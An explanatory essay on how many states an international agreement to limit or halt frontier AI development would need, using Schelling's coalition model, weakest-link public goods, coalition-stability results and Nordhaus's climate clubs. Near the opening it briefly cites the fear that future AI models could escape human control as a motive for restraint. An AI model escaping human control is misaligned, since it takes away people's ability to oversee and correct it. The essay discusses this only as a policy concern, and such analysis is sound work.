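# How few participants an effective frontier AI restraint regime would need

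## What would be restrained, and what counts as effective

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies make the strongest of them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that Chinese models trail by about seven months. Over the past few years, researchers, campaigners and some politicians have proposed that states agree to limit, slow or halt the development of frontier models. They fear that future models could escape human control, help terrorists build weapons or upset the military balance. A restraint regime is such an agreement, including its rules for checking and enforcement. Its members are the states that join it.

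Published views on which states must stop training more capable AI for a halt to work range from one country to all of them. A bill in the United States Congress would use national law alone to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States and China to pause together, according to Semafor. Finke assumes an agreement among the NATO states and China, more than thirty governments in all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, holds that a halt must reach every country. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions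 about what would stop, for how long, how sure everyone wants to be that the halt will work, and what the listed states are supposed to do.

### Training a model and running it

Developers train a model by running a program that processes an enormous body of data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training runs on AI chips, specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says a frontier model needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them at once. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three Berkeley professors say that going well beyond OpenAI's Astra, one of the strongest current models, would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years.

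Chips in such numbers need a building and a power supply to match. Finke cites twelve months as the fastest planned construction time for a data centre that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and roughly four months for the quickest frontier facility built so far. Skilled people are scarce too, and Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands could contribute to the relevant research. Algorithms, the remaining ingredient, are much harder for a regime to control because algorithmic progress (better methods that reduce the compute needed for a given capability) spreads across borders more easily than data centres do.

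Running a finished model is harder to restrain than training one. Barnett notes that a model trained on 100,000 chips can run on a single cluster of only a few, and that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, no state could convince a rival that it had deleted every copy. A regime that acts before training needs fewer states, because it has to deal only with the owners of very large clusters, who live in few countries, while one that acts afterwards has to deal with anyone who owns a handful of chips. This difference may shrink, since developers can now improve a model's performance by letting it run longer on a problem, and Barnett concedes that the sharp line between training and running reflects current methods.

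### From reporting to a halt

The weakest restraint only requires states to share information. Washington and Beijing have got about this far. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes their September agreement to hold talks. American officials now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which is much broader than its meaning in the treaty proposals. In September the two governments also discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it had not opened by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would go a little further and have countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on technical means of verification. None of these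 measures limits AI training, and President Trump opposes rules that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Under licensing, a government lets developers proceed only on conditions it approves. One state can do this alone, but only for companies within its reach.

Agreed pacing, in which members keep developing AI but at a speed they set together, is more demanding. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help build the means for it, writing that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) disputes that these tools are lacking. It proposes that the United States and China place inspectors in each other's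 laboratories, with read-only access to code, logs and messages. The inspectors could then enforce fairly detailed limits on how long AI agents may work unattended, how much computing goes to automated AI research, or which skills a company may develop in post-training, the later stage that improves a model at particular tasks.

A training threshold is an amount of training compute above which a regime forbids or monitors training. The MIRI draft forbids runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A threshold is easier to check than a limit on pace, but it restrains less than it seems to. Finke points out that a compute cap does not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models developers can train under it.

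A halt is meant to stop capabilities from growing at all, so the MIRI draft limits research in addition to setting a threshold, and contemplates a halt lasting decades. The Berkeley professors in Mint would reach a similar result by having factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones.

Barnett argues that weaker restraints mostly need as much checking as stricter ones. A government that wants only to slow AI, or to steer it, still has to know what large clusters are doing and whether its rivals are slowing too. The exceptions are regimes built on legal liability or company reporting, which accept much lower assurance. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft, so this is not independent support for a halt, but the argument holds for anyone who wants to verify a slowdown.

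### Why strength and length add states

Suppose a regime is meant to forbid some level of capability for a period *D*. For each non-member, let *T* be the time it would take to reach that level unhindered. If any non-member's *T* is shorter than *D*, the regime fails unless members recruit that state or delay it until *D* has passed.

A stronger restraint shortens *T* for everyone, because a lower ceiling is easier to reach. It also makes evasion easier to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, argues that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today, but that one becomes feasible as the threshold falls, since simpler chips would then be enough to exceed it. Reporting sets no ceiling, and a single state can usefully begin it. Agreed pacing lies between these two. Its ceiling rises over time, so a non-member that advances more slowly than the ceiling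 never reaches it.

The length of the restraint matters through *D*. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how far the present frontier is from superintelligence. Proposals ask for longer periods. Finke suggests five years to begin with, the Berkeley professors speak of a decade or more, and the MIRI draft allows for several decades. If those guesses are right, even the two leading powers would have to restrain others as well as themselves to sustain a five-year pause. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) urges individual countries to pause now, but does not expect any of them to be willing to hold back for long while competitors continue.

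### Three measures of effectiveness

A regime can succeed or fail in what it prevents, in how long it prevents it, and in how much assurance it gives.

What a restraint regime must prevent depends on its purpose, and Finke warns that signatories may not share one. Some may worry about rogue AI, others about engineered pandemics, military instability or unemployment. A pact that aims only to calm a military race between two powers works if both keep it, but a pact against superintelligence fails if a third state builds it. Scher and colleagues contrast a superintelligence pact with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which people generally credit with limiting the number of nuclear states although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons. In their view, a single superintelligence anywhere would be comparable to a mass nuclear exchange, so a regime against it cannot allow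 any exceptions.

A pause can delay development by less than its own length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical treatment of pacing, includes a case in which computing power keeps growing while a laboratory waits. The first milestone after the pause arrives late by the full length of the pause, but the laboratory then catches up, so the last milestone is delayed by less. In the paper's scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to accumulated hazard during the wait and subtracts 0.201 later. A pause that begins at month 12.8 leaves the total unchanged, and a later one raises it. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that the danger of advancing grows only in proportion to speed. If it grows faster, the rush after a pause could cancel the benefit. If members of an agreement don't restrict chip production, the end of the agreement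 may therefore be more dangerous than its beginning.

Assurance is each member's confidence that the others are complying and that nobody outside is doing what members have given up. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) treats restraint as rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. Choussat and Khoja think the world's chips are easy enough to count from manufacturers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use. Barnett is more doubtful, because smuggled chips leave few records and states may refuse to open military data centres. The risk also depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share of the total, so a regime that tracks 99 per cent of the world's chips could still miss enough for one large training run. A regime that seeks high assurance must therefore also monitor countries that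 have no frontier developer and may never have one.

### How an agreement would end

Under most proposals, the limits would eventually loosen. Finke separates a relaxation condition, which raises the compute cap, from a termination condition, which permanently ends the agreement, and then looks for precedents in arms-control and environmental treaties. Those treaties mainly specify how a single dissatisfied state may leave, and none specifies when its purpose has been met and the whole agreement may lapse.

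Finke judges possible conditions by accuracy (whether they track the real risk), respect for sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, in that order of importance. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but does not track danger, and developers who expect it can prepare to surge while they wait. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness would be a more accurate signal, though experts might never agree that enough had been made. Finke proposes combining the two in a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for safe development, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the members could not accept those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

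Finke includes the withdrawal clause mainly because a non-member might realistically develop frontier AI, and would not recommend it otherwise. The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which a lagging non-member obtains enough chips for a run at the cap and starts building a data centre. Members need to hear of a withdrawal early enough to stay ahead. The figure depends on today's construction times and assumes that members cannot reliably foresee the build-up. Each capable state outside the agreement therefore weakens the commitment among members, a drawback of small membership that a simple count of frontier developers leaves out.

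### Four different counts

Arguments about how many participants are needed tend to conflate the states that must negotiate, those that must restrain themselves, those that must withhold supplies, and those that others must monitor or pressure.

Very few parties need to negotiate the agreement. The MIRI draft begins with an executive council of the United States and China, on the reasoning that an agreement is easier to adapt if few parties have to consent to changes.

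A state must restrain itself if it could reach the forbidden level in time and nobody can hold it back by other means. The number of such states depends on *T* and *D*, and therefore on the choice of restraint.

Withholding supplies depends on a different set of governments. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them. Two South Korean companies and one American company make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* cites these bottlenecks as the reason tracking new chips is feasible. A government can guard such a bottleneck without limiting its own AI. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration to protect AI supply chains and stop theft and smuggling.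 The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign. According to VOA, the declaration's framework covers sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, not the signatories' own training runs.

Any country that chips can reach could need to be watched or pressured. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to deal with a few holdouts, unless they have enough untracked chips to defeat the whole effort. On this basis, MIRI argues that a coalition that controls chips, factories and cloud access can be effective without worldwide adoption.

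Separating the counts resolves some apparent contradictions. Scher and colleagues write that a halt must extend to all countries, and also that a sufficiently worried coalition headed by the United States and China could secure one. Both can be true because a smaller group of states could lead a halt that forbids building a superintelligence in any country.

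## The smallest group that can succeed and the smallest that gains

An effective restraint regime must prevent dangerous development everywhere, including in states that never join. Its members must also gain from belonging, because no world government can force them to sign up. These requirements set two different minimum sizes. A group is sufficient if its own restraint, together with what it can do to outsiders, prevents dangerous development everywhere. A group is self-supporting if its members are better off restraining themselves even if nobody else does. A group can meet either condition without meeting the other.

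### Schelling's k

The idea of a self-supporting group comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) analysed choices between two options in which each person's result depends on how many others choose each one. The title refers to ice hockey players who played without helmets because the others did, although one of them said that if the league required helmets, everybody would wear them and nobody would mind. Ratifying a treaty is a choice of this kind. Once negotiators have a text, each state either joins or stays out.

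Schelling's main case is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, defined by four conditions. Everyone faces the same two options, carrying on as usual or restraint, with the same payoffs. Each individual does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Each individual also does better the more of the others choose restraint. Finally, there is some number *k*, greater than one, such that if *k* or more people restrain themselves, they do better than if everybody had carried on, but if fewer than *k* do, they don't.

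So *k* is the size of the smallest coalition whose members gain even if no one else joins. If *k* equals the whole population, only a universal agreement is worth signing. If *k* is smaller, the members still gain, though those who stay out gain more. The members can do little about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that they would harm themselves if they punished outsiders by giving up their own efforts.

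### An example with ten states

Suppose ten identical states are developing frontier AI. A state that restrains itself loses income or military standing worth 3, but lowers the danger a little, which is worth 1 to every state, including itself. Whatever the others do, restraint leaves that state worse off by 2, so a state acting alone keeps developing AI. But if *k* states restrain themselves together, each gains *k* and loses 3, for a net of *k* − 3.

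| States that restrain themselves | Each of them nets | Each other state gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 | 56 |
| 10 | 7 | – | 70 |

Three states break even, so four is the smallest group that gains. In general, if each state that restrains itself gives up *c* and provides *b* to every state, the smallest group that gains has a size equal to the first whole number above *c*/*b*. The six outsiders get 4 each without restraining themselves, which raises the separate problem of whether the four would stay.

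We can't tell from this calculation whether four states are enough to make the world safe. If the danger becomes tolerable only when eight states stop, four states would gain from an agreement that fails, and the smallest sufficient group would be twice the smallest self-supporting one. If two states were enough, those two would succeed, but each would lose 1, and the other eight would have to compensate them. Schelling similarly noticed that the number of restrainers that is best for everyone taken together can be smaller than *k*, in which case some people lose for the benefit of others unless the winners share their gains.

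The value of *k* can also change with the number of outsiders. If whalers want a lighthouse, a fixed number of them can cover its cost however many others use the light. But if they want to save the whales, no number of them will gain from restraint when enough other vessels hunt without limit. Schelling gives the example of a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels operate at once. With 100 owners, 90 can solve the problem by operating only a third of the time, which puts 30 of their vessels in the harbour alongside the 10 whose owners ignore the rule. With 120 owners, all of them have to take part.

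Restraint of frontier AI resembles the harbour and whale cases more than the lighthouse case because its benefit depends on what outsiders do. Each new state that becomes able to train dangerous models can therefore raise the number of members needed, even if nothing changes among the existing members.

### A definition of a sufficient group

Comparing *T*, the time a state needs to reach the forbidden level, with *D*, the length of the restraint, allows a more exact definition. Let *S* be a group of states that all keep their promise not to develop the forbidden AI, and let *T*<sub>j</sub>(*S*) be the time that an outside state *j* would take once the group has done whatever it can to slow it down. Then *S* is sufficient if

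*T*<sub>j</sub>(*S*) > *D* for every state *j* outside *S*.

This definition concerns which states are in the group as well as how many. Several quite different groups could satisfy it, and one might include a supplier country with no frontier developer of its own. But if the group can do nothing to outsiders, it has to include every state whose own *T* is shorter than *D*. These are the capable states for that regime.

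Some treaty drafts try to extend the group's reach in this way. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reproduces a treaty article that forbids parties to develop artificial superintelligence and requires them to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to dissuade and prevent development in non-party states. Members would therefore have to tolerate such measures even against friendly states.

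### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

In the ten-state example, each state's restraint adds the same amount to everyone's benefit. Economists used to assume that all public goods work like this. A public good is something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the amount available to everyone can depend on individual contributions in other ways. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is the contribution of member *i* and *X* is the amount available, then:

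- for a sum of efforts, *X* = Σ *x*<sub>i</sub>;
- for a single best effort, or best shot, *X* = max *x*<sub>i</sub>;
- for a weakest link, *X* = min *x*<sub>i</sub>, which gives every member a veto.

The economist Scott Barrett applied these types to relations between states in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting greenhouse gases is a sum of efforts, since the atmosphere responds to total emissions wherever the cuts occur. The discovery of polio vaccines was a single best effort, in which researchers in the United States developed vaccines that people around the world used. Eradicating a disease is a weakest link, because the effort fails if even one country does not eliminate it. Anomaly (2009), reviewing a later book by Barrett, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter for the climate but cannot be left out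 of a campaign to eradicate polio.

These examples are mostly of goods that states produce, whereas under a restraint regime states refrain from doing something. The formulas still apply if refraining counts as a contribution of 1 and developing as 0. Under the weakest-link formula, *X* is then 1 only if everyone who could develop the technology refrains.

The number of participants needed depends on the kind of AI policy. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats shared safety standards as a sum of efforts, technical breakthroughs such as new verification methods as a best shot, and basic monitoring as a weakest link, because unsafe development in any country could create risks for all. A safety breakthrough needs only one capable laboratory, while a ban on superintelligence may need every capable state.

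### The same example as a weakest link

Suppose there are still ten states and refraining still costs each of them 3, but any of the ten could build a superintelligence, and nobody benefits unless all of them refrain. If they all do, each receives 10, so the best outcome is still a net gain of 7 for every state. If only nine refrain, each of the nine loses 3. The smallest group that gains is now ten, and so is the smallest sufficient group.

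Now suppose that only six of the ten states are capable. Those six can secure the benefit alone, each netting 7, and the other four receive 10 because they had nothing to give up. The smallest group that can succeed and the smallest that gains are now both six, the number of capable states.

This form requires more members than the first example, but in one respect it makes cooperation easier. Once nine states have refrained, the tenth gains a net 7 by joining them and 0 by carrying on, so it joins. It cannot free ride, because its own refusal would destroy the benefit. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

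The result applies to AI only if every capable government is worried enough about the danger. The tenth state in the example expects only 3 from carrying on. If it expects 12, because it believes that it would win a decisive advantage and that the danger is exaggerated, it prefers to carry on whatever the others do. Barrett makes the same distinction for smallpox. Once every other country has eliminated a disease, the last one normally has a strong incentive to follow, since vaccination can then stop, and eradication requires only coordination. If the last country would not gain by eliminating the disease, eradication becomes a prisoner's dilemma. de Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise separates AI coordination problems, in which individual and collective interests mostly align, from competitive races, in which they diverge. A weakest-link regime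 is a coordination problem only if governments are worried enough.

The nine could pay the tenth to join. The tenth would receive 10 and give up 12, so a payment of 0.3 from each of the nine would leave all ten ahead. But Olson argues in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when an agreement needs everybody, a single holdout has extraordinary bargaining power and may demand most of the gain, and that any member can hold out this way. So requiring unanimity makes agreement less likely. A regime that could succeed without one or two capable states would have an advantage in negotiation, even if the aim were to include them all.

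### What lowers the count

Many states lack the means to build frontier AI, and a weakest-link regime does not need them to take part unless they acquire those means. Olson describes a similar case among companies that agree to keep prices high. Such cartels need almost complete participation because an outside company can usually expand and take the whole benefit, but they can survive a holdout whose costs rise steeply as it expands. A state that cannot obtain many more chips is in roughly the same position as that holdout, so its refusal to sign matters less than it would if the state could build ten data centres the following year.

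A longer delay can require more participants. Suppose that the six capable states in the example would need 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and 20 years to build a superintelligence unhindered, and that the other four could never do it. A five-year delay requires the first three states, a ten-year delay requires four, and a permanent ban requires all six. A ban would require still more if the technology became cheap enough for any of the other four to build it. A delay of decades, which Scher and colleagues allow for, would require almost every state on this list, although their regime isn't meant to be permanent.

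Members may also be able to hold back a state that does not join. In the ten-year case, if the first three states could slow the fourth from seven years to more than ten by withholding chips, those three would be a sufficient group. If each of the three gains 10 from the delay, loses 3 through its own restraint and loses *e* through enforcement, its net gain is 7 − *e*, so the group remains self-supporting as long as *e* is less than 7. The three would still rather have the fourth as a willing member, provided the compensation it requires for joining is less than what they would lose by stopping it.

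The number of participants needed can differ between hazards because it depends on means, time and enforcement. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), international coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere, but its effectiveness depends on covering the actors and activities relevant to the hazard, and it has to deal with gaps that cross-border development and use create. A universal ban could therefore place demanding limits on a few states and require the rest to do little more than report chip imports.

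### Does one developer endanger everyone?

The weakest-link version depends on Scher and colleagues' view that one superintelligence built anywhere would be a catastrophe for every state. They start from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building a superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. If that is right, restraint by nine states out of ten would achieve almost nothing.

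*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* breaks a version of this claim into four subclaims that must all be true, the first being that developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques. The whole claim can be much less likely than any one subclaim. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 per cent. The paper adds that the case for a treaty depends on two further claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that states must enact it now, and finds that the book argues these far less fully.

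Other evidence offered for the premise supports a weaker claim. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that researchers favour international agreements partly because harms from AI cannot be contained within one jurisdiction. This is a good reason for states to cooperate, but it does not show that one developer is enough to cause nearly all of the harm, as the weakest-link case requires. Greenhouse gases also cross borders, yet the total reduction in emissions is the sum of each country's cuts.

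Suppose again that all ten states can build a superintelligence. Each one that does has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe that lowers every state's payoff by 30. If *m* states build, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. Restraint still lowers a state's own payoff by 3.

If *p* is 95 per cent, a single builder leaves a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe. Restraint by nine states would reduce each one's expected loss by only about 1.5, less than the cost of 3. The smallest self-supporting group is therefore ten, as in the weakest-link example.

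If *p* is 10 per cent, ten builders produce a 65 per cent chance of catastrophe, five produce 41 per cent and one produces 10 per cent. In this case, each state that stops makes an appreciable difference. If three states stop, the chance falls to 52 per cent, which reduces each one's expected losses by about 3.9, so three is the smallest self-supporting group. If governments would accept a risk of 20 per cent, eight of the ten would have to stop, and if they would accept none, all ten would. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, uses the term "weaker link" for goods that lie between the sum and the weakest link but nearer the weakest link.

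These figures are only illustrations. Scher and colleagues note that many people put the chance of human extinction from future AI advances at around 10 per cent, but that estimate covers AI development as a whole, and nobody has a reliable one for each developer. Treating the developers' risks as independent is also a strong assumption. If every developer uses similar methods that share a flaw, the first builder accounts for most of the risk and additional builders add little. This brings back the weakest-link case even when the overall probability is modest.

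Effective defences would also weaken the premise. If carefully built AI could contain a dangerous system made elsewhere, one outside developer would no longer undo everyone else's restraint. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures require advanced capabilities, so the defenders might have to keep developing what they want outsiders to give up. Governments may also prefer defence for selfish reasons. For bioterrorism, Barrett expects countries to spend too little on preventing attacks and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Each country receives only a fraction of the global benefit of prevention and cannot rely on others to do their part.

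### When one or two large states pay

Schelling's model assumes identical states, but real states differ. Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member gains so much from a collective good that it would provide the good even if no other member contributed. In an "intermediate" group, no member would do this alone, but each is large enough for the others to notice whether it contributes, and the group may or may not provide the good. In a "latent" group, usually a very large one, no member's contribution is noticeable, and the group does not provide the good without coercion or rewards separate from the good itself. Groups whose members have very unequal interests in a collective good are more likely to provide it than equal groups of the same size.

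In the first version of the ten-state example, benefits add up. If one state has much more to lose from dangerous AI, each act of restraint might be worth 4 to it. That state would give up 3 by restraining itself and gain 4, so it would do so even if no other state did. The smallest self-supporting group would then have one member.

Fewer participants can be enough when some are large, even if none is privileged. Schelling notes that his model can count a larger actor as a coalition of two, provided that it affects others and is affected by them in the same proportion. If two states in the example each counted as two, they alone would make up the four units that a self-supporting group needs. An agreement between two large powers might therefore benefit both where one between two small states would not.

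But Olson only presumes that a privileged group will obtain its collective good. Members may each wait for another to pay, and their bargaining can fail. In the campaign to eradicate smallpox, voluntary contributions were miserly and the campaign nearly failed, even though the United States could have paid for all the international assistance and recovered the money within a year. Barrett cites figures of about $150 million a year for the benefit to the United States and $98 million for total international assistance over the whole campaign.

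A privileged state can provide a lighthouse by paying for it, but stopping its own AI development does not stop anybody else's. Under the weakest-link premise, a large power willing to bear the whole cost still has to persuade, compensate or obstruct every other capable state. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might act as a privileged group in AI safety, for example by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests, but warn that uncoordinated decisions by individual powers could add to the race and reduce the benefit to everyone.

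## Free riding and the size of stable agreements

A group can gain from restraint and still lose members, because each member might gain more by leaving. In the first ten-state example, four states that restrained themselves netted 1 each. If one left while the other three kept their promise, it would get 3. This is free riding, which means enjoying the benefits of others' restraint without bearing its costs. Since nobody can force states to belong, an agreement lasts only if every member prefers staying to leaving.

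### Why the standard model stops at three

In the ten-state example, states could only restrain themselves or carry on. The usual model of environmental agreements lets each state choose how much to contribute, for example how far to cut its emissions. There are *N* identical states. If one of them contributes *q* and all of them together contribute *Q*, its payoff is

*bQ* − *cq*²/2.

Here *b* is the value of each unit to every state, and *c* sets how fast the cost rises. The first cuts cost little, and the cost of each further cut rises steadily.

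A state acting alone contributes until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to that state, which happens at *q* = *b*/*c*. A coalition of *k* states that maximises its joint payoff values each unit at *kb*, because *k* members benefit from it, so each member contributes *kb*/*c*. The total is then *Q* = (*b*/*c*)(*N* − *k* + *k*²), and the payoffs are:

- for a member, (*b*²/*c*)(*N* − *k* + *k*²/2);
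- for an outsider, (*b*²/*c*)(*N* − *k* + *k*² − 1/2).

The outsider always does better when *k* is more than one. But a member that is thinking of leaving has to compare its payoff with what it would get as an outsider to a smaller coalition, since the remaining *k* − 1 members would each reduce their contributions. It stays if

*N* − *k* + *k*²/2 ≥ *N* − (*k* − 1) + (*k* − 1)² − 1/2,

which simplifies to *k*² − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 0, or (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0. This is true only when *k* lies between 1 and 3. *N* has dropped out, so the largest stable coalition has three members whether the world has ten states or two hundred. With exactly three, a member is indifferent between staying and leaving, so Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, gives the size as two or three.

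With ten states, and *b* and *c* both equal to 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | – | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 12 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 | 22 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 | 100 |

All ten states would be far better off in a universal agreement, but it would not hold. A state that left would save 49.5 in costs and lose only 18 in benefits, because each of the other nine would reduce its contribution by just one unit. In this example, two states are enough for a self-supporting group, and the largest group that would hold together has three, which would achieve little more than no agreement.

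Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) uses two models. The first determines the number of signatories, the terms of the agreement and the behaviour of outsiders together. In the second, states play the same game indefinitely and can punish cheats, but only in ways they would not later want to negotiate away. In both models, agreements can do little when many countries share the resource.

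Barrett's result is discouraging for an AI restraint regime only if the number of states able to build the forbidden systems is well above three, or is likely to become so. If only three could build them, a stable coalition of three would include every state with anything to give up.

### Models with larger coalitions

Real agreements are larger than the theory predicts. Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, give an average of 25 countries per environmental agreement and report that more than three quarters have over five. Some economists call this the "Paradox of International Agreements". One explanation is that many treaties require little. Nordhaus cites a later review by Barrett, which found that very few treaties on global public goods made countries invest much more than they would have anyway. The review also found that the successful ones penalised outsiders.

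Harstad offers another explanation, in which an agreement can limit emissions but cannot specify how much each country invests in green technology. Countries expect the next agreement to demand deeper cuts from them if they have more green technology, so they invest little when the next negotiation is near. If an expected member stays away, the others assume it will return and sign only a short agreement, to avoid committing themselves to weak terms for years. Investment then falls because the next negotiation is close, and this hurts the absent country too. The threat of a short agreement is credible because signing one is in the others' interest. Under some conditions, it can sustain a much larger coalition, possibly one that achieves the best outcome for the whole world. If the agreement can also specify investment, the threat disappears and few countries join, as in Barrett's model.

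It isn't obvious what would play the part of green technology in an AI agreement, though verification equipment that benefits every member is one possibility. If there is an equivalent, a term fixed in advance, such as the five years Finke suggests, would weaken the threat, because members could no longer respond to a country staying out by signing a shorter agreement. Harstad advises letting the final members negotiate the duration after they have committed to joining.

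Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, drop a different assumption, that signatories maximise their joint payoff. They find that when signatories cooperate only partially, the coalition can be large and can grow over time. The limit of three therefore depends on particular assumptions about what members promise and how they react to a departure, while the incentive to free ride arises under a much wider range of assumptions.

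### Making it costly to stay out

Nordhaus keeps the pessimistic model but changes the payoffs. In his climate club, members adopt a minimum domestic carbon price and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to make countries join.

He tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India. Each region joins if doing so raises its income after accounting for climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and the effect of tariffs. He combined target prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 per ton of carbon dioxide with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent, making 44 regimes, and searched for coalitions that no region or group of regions would want to join or leave.

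With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At the two lowest prices, a tariff of 2 per cent or more brought in every region. At $50, a 2 per cent tariff produced shifting coalitions that averaged about three regions, while a 5 per cent tariff achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring everyone in. In an example with a $25 price and all other high-income countries already in the club, the United States would lose a net $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, and gain $44.1 billion if the tariff were 4 per cent. Nordhaus also ran the model without penalties, starting with the original members of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and the coalition collapsed in every simulation.

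The club fails at high carbon prices because the cost of membership rises steeply with the target price while the penalty for staying out does not. Similarly, a penalty large enough to make states report their AI training runs might be much too small to make them stop training. Nordhaus's tariff benefits the countries that impose it, unlike many sanctions. A state that refuses to sell chips to outsiders, for example, loses the revenue. He also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate and that governments amend trade law to permit the tariff. The Montreal Protocol on ozone restricted trade with non-parties, so the idea has a precedent. But Nordhaus presents his own figures as an extended example, not a treaty proposal.

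The 2015 model covers a single period, so it could not show whether a club would survive as carbon prices rose. *Dynamic climate clubs* (Nordhaus 2021) extended the analysis to many periods. In the working paper, *Climate Club Futures*, Nordhaus explains that he made this change because single-period models had suggested limits on the strength of clubs and made deep cuts look difficult. A single-period model of an AI pause would also miss how the incentive to leave changes over time. If members keep accumulating chips during the pause, each can gain more by leaving in the fourth year than in the first.

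### What an AI free rider gains and risks

A country that keeps burning coal while others cut back saves money and enjoys a better climate. A state that keeps developing AI while others stop avoids the burden of restraint and may also gain a lead, which becomes easier to win as more rivals stop. This makes free riding more tempting with AI than with coal. But a country that burns coal suffers only a small part of the damage it causes, less than 10 per cent on average in Nordhaus's estimate. A state that lost control of a superintelligence would be among the first victims, so states have a selfish reason to hold back.

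The kind of game the states are playing depends on which of these effects is stronger. In the table, the two games differ only in what a state gets if it races while the other refrains.

| This state | The other state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | Refrains | 10 | 10 |
| Races | Refrains | 12 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Refrains | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1. In the trust dilemma, each state does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. The problem is then to convince each state that the other will refrain.

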